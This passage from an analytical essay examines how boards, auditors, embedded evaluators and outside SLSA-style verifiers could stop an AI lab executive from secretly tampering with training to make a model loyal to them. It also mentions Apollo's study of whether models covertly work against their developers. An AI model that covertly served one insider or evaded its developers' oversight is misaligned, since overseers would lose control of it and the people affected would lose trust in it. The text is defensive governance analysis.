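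A company's board is an obvious candidate for such an outsider because it normally appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Six AI companies promised to give a board committee a role in safety when their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document, on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The committee is also responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

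The accord mainly concerns what models can do. Companies are supposed to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from gaining unintended access to technical systems. As the law firm summarizes them, none of the four layers specifically addresses employees or executives who tamper with a model. An auditor could therefore examine all the monitoring without checking who can use the signing key.

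The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. Business Standard notes that it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes it for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells such assessments and has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but her objection is sound. She gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it now evaluates, and warns that a favourable report with a narrow scope could mislead customers.

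When the adversary is an executive, the most important conflict of interest is the executive's power over the auditor's contract. The board committee should choose the auditor, decide what the audit covers, and receive the report before management can change it. The audit should include the access lists for the build platform and every recent change to the verifier's expectations.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment for the board committees is weaker, because the companies "will aim" to have them meet by 31 January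 to review compliance with the accord.

A board committee also has weaknesses. An executive who controls most of the voting shares may be able to replace its members. Directors have other work and usually can't tell whether a change to the training code is harmful. They are better suited to a few clear decisions, such as whether to recognize a new build platform or let a new group of people approve production code. If an outside log also recorded every change in the committee's membership, an executive couldn't secretly replace a difficult director.

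A legal requirement for audits would be stronger than a promise because an executive couldn't simply cancel them. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois has introduced safety audits, that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation and stronger corporate governance. The accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". Anyone relying on a mandatory audit should still check its scope, because an audit of how a model behaves in tests may not reveal that an executive has changed the rules for approving its training code.

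### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Outside evaluators who work inside the company could notice things an annual audit would miss. After Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 to do the same. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with the research organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise.

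The access is still considerable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will also receive records of interventions in training. If the records are complete, they could reveal that someone changed a dataset or grader partway through a run.

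But the assessors are mainly studying the models. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. If an executive had secretly made a model loyal to themselves, it would be following one developer's intentions against those of the others. An assessment of this case has to specify whose intentions count, which SLSA also leaves unclear.

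The rules on talking to staff matter most for detecting an adversary who is an executive. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes the assessors much less useful to an employee who wants to report a senior executive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

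OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list. The approval process may protect trade secrets, but a company could do that with confidentiality agreements and still let assessors listen to anyone who approaches them.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An executive could therefore keep an employee's account out of the report, but readers might still learn that something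 was missing.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. The article also describes an earlier investigation, in which three researchers had only six days on site in total to examine OpenAI's role in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

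Apollo's team of six will have four months, which is long enough to watch an entire 60-day pretraining run. However, an executive could wait until the team leaves before acting. A laboratory that wants evaluators to deter its own leaders should always have some evaluators present and let those who leave keep a copy of the log.

### A verifier that works for someone else

If another company serves the laboratory's model to customers, that company can run its own verifier with its own root of trust. SLSA allows the producer to propose expectations, and consumers may have to accept each change before it takes effect. If the laboratory's executive then created a confidential repository for the production model, the hosting company would receive a request to trust it. The hosting company could ask the laboratory's board committee to confirm the request.

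Large customers could also require this in their contracts. SLSA suggests that customers could prefer vendors with credible evidence for their claims, make SLSA a condition of purchase, or insist on certification by an auditor they trust. A contract could also require the laboratory to give notice before it changes who can approve production code.

Another possibility is what SLSA calls a monitor, a service that checks the provenance of a set of packages and publishes the results. A monitor should also publish its expectations, so outsiders can see when they change. A secretive laboratory might agree to publish only a digest of the expectations and show the full text to the monitor. Outsiders would then see when the expectations changed but not how.

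An outside verifier is better at exposing an open change of rules than a forged record, because it will accept a false record that the laboratory's platform has signed. The controls on administrators are therefore still necessary. The verifier also can't see a model that the laboratory runs only on its own machines, unless attested hardware proves what those machines are running.

The laboratory could combine these controls. Suppose it appoints a third maintainer of the expectations and requires two of the three to approve any change. With the executive's values from the recruitment model, a = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the executive has a 10% chance of recruiting two of them before anyone reports. Suppose a change also needs a signature from either of two people at an outside firm, whose careers don't depend on the executive. If a and r are the same for them as for the engineer's colleagues, 0.02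 and 0.5, the executive has about a 3% chance of recruiting one of them. The chance of getting all the signatures is then about 0.3%.

This figure covers only dishonest approvals, but an outsider may also approve a bad change in good faith. The firm's staff won't know the training pipeline well, and an executive can usually find a respectable reason for a new repository. The laboratory could make the decision easier by giving the firm a short list of conditions: the board committee knows about the change, the new reviewers don't all report to the same manager, and three days have passed since the maintainers proposed it. The delay gives employees time to object. In an emergency, the laboratory can keep serving the previous model, so waiting should rarely cause serious harm.

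The outside firm's contract should be with the board committee, and the firm should have to tell the committee and the largest customers if anyone ends the contract early. If the board knows what the executive is doing and approves, the objection has to come from outside the company. To a customer, the laboratory is then a malicious producer, and the customer can only refuse its models or rely on courts and regulators.
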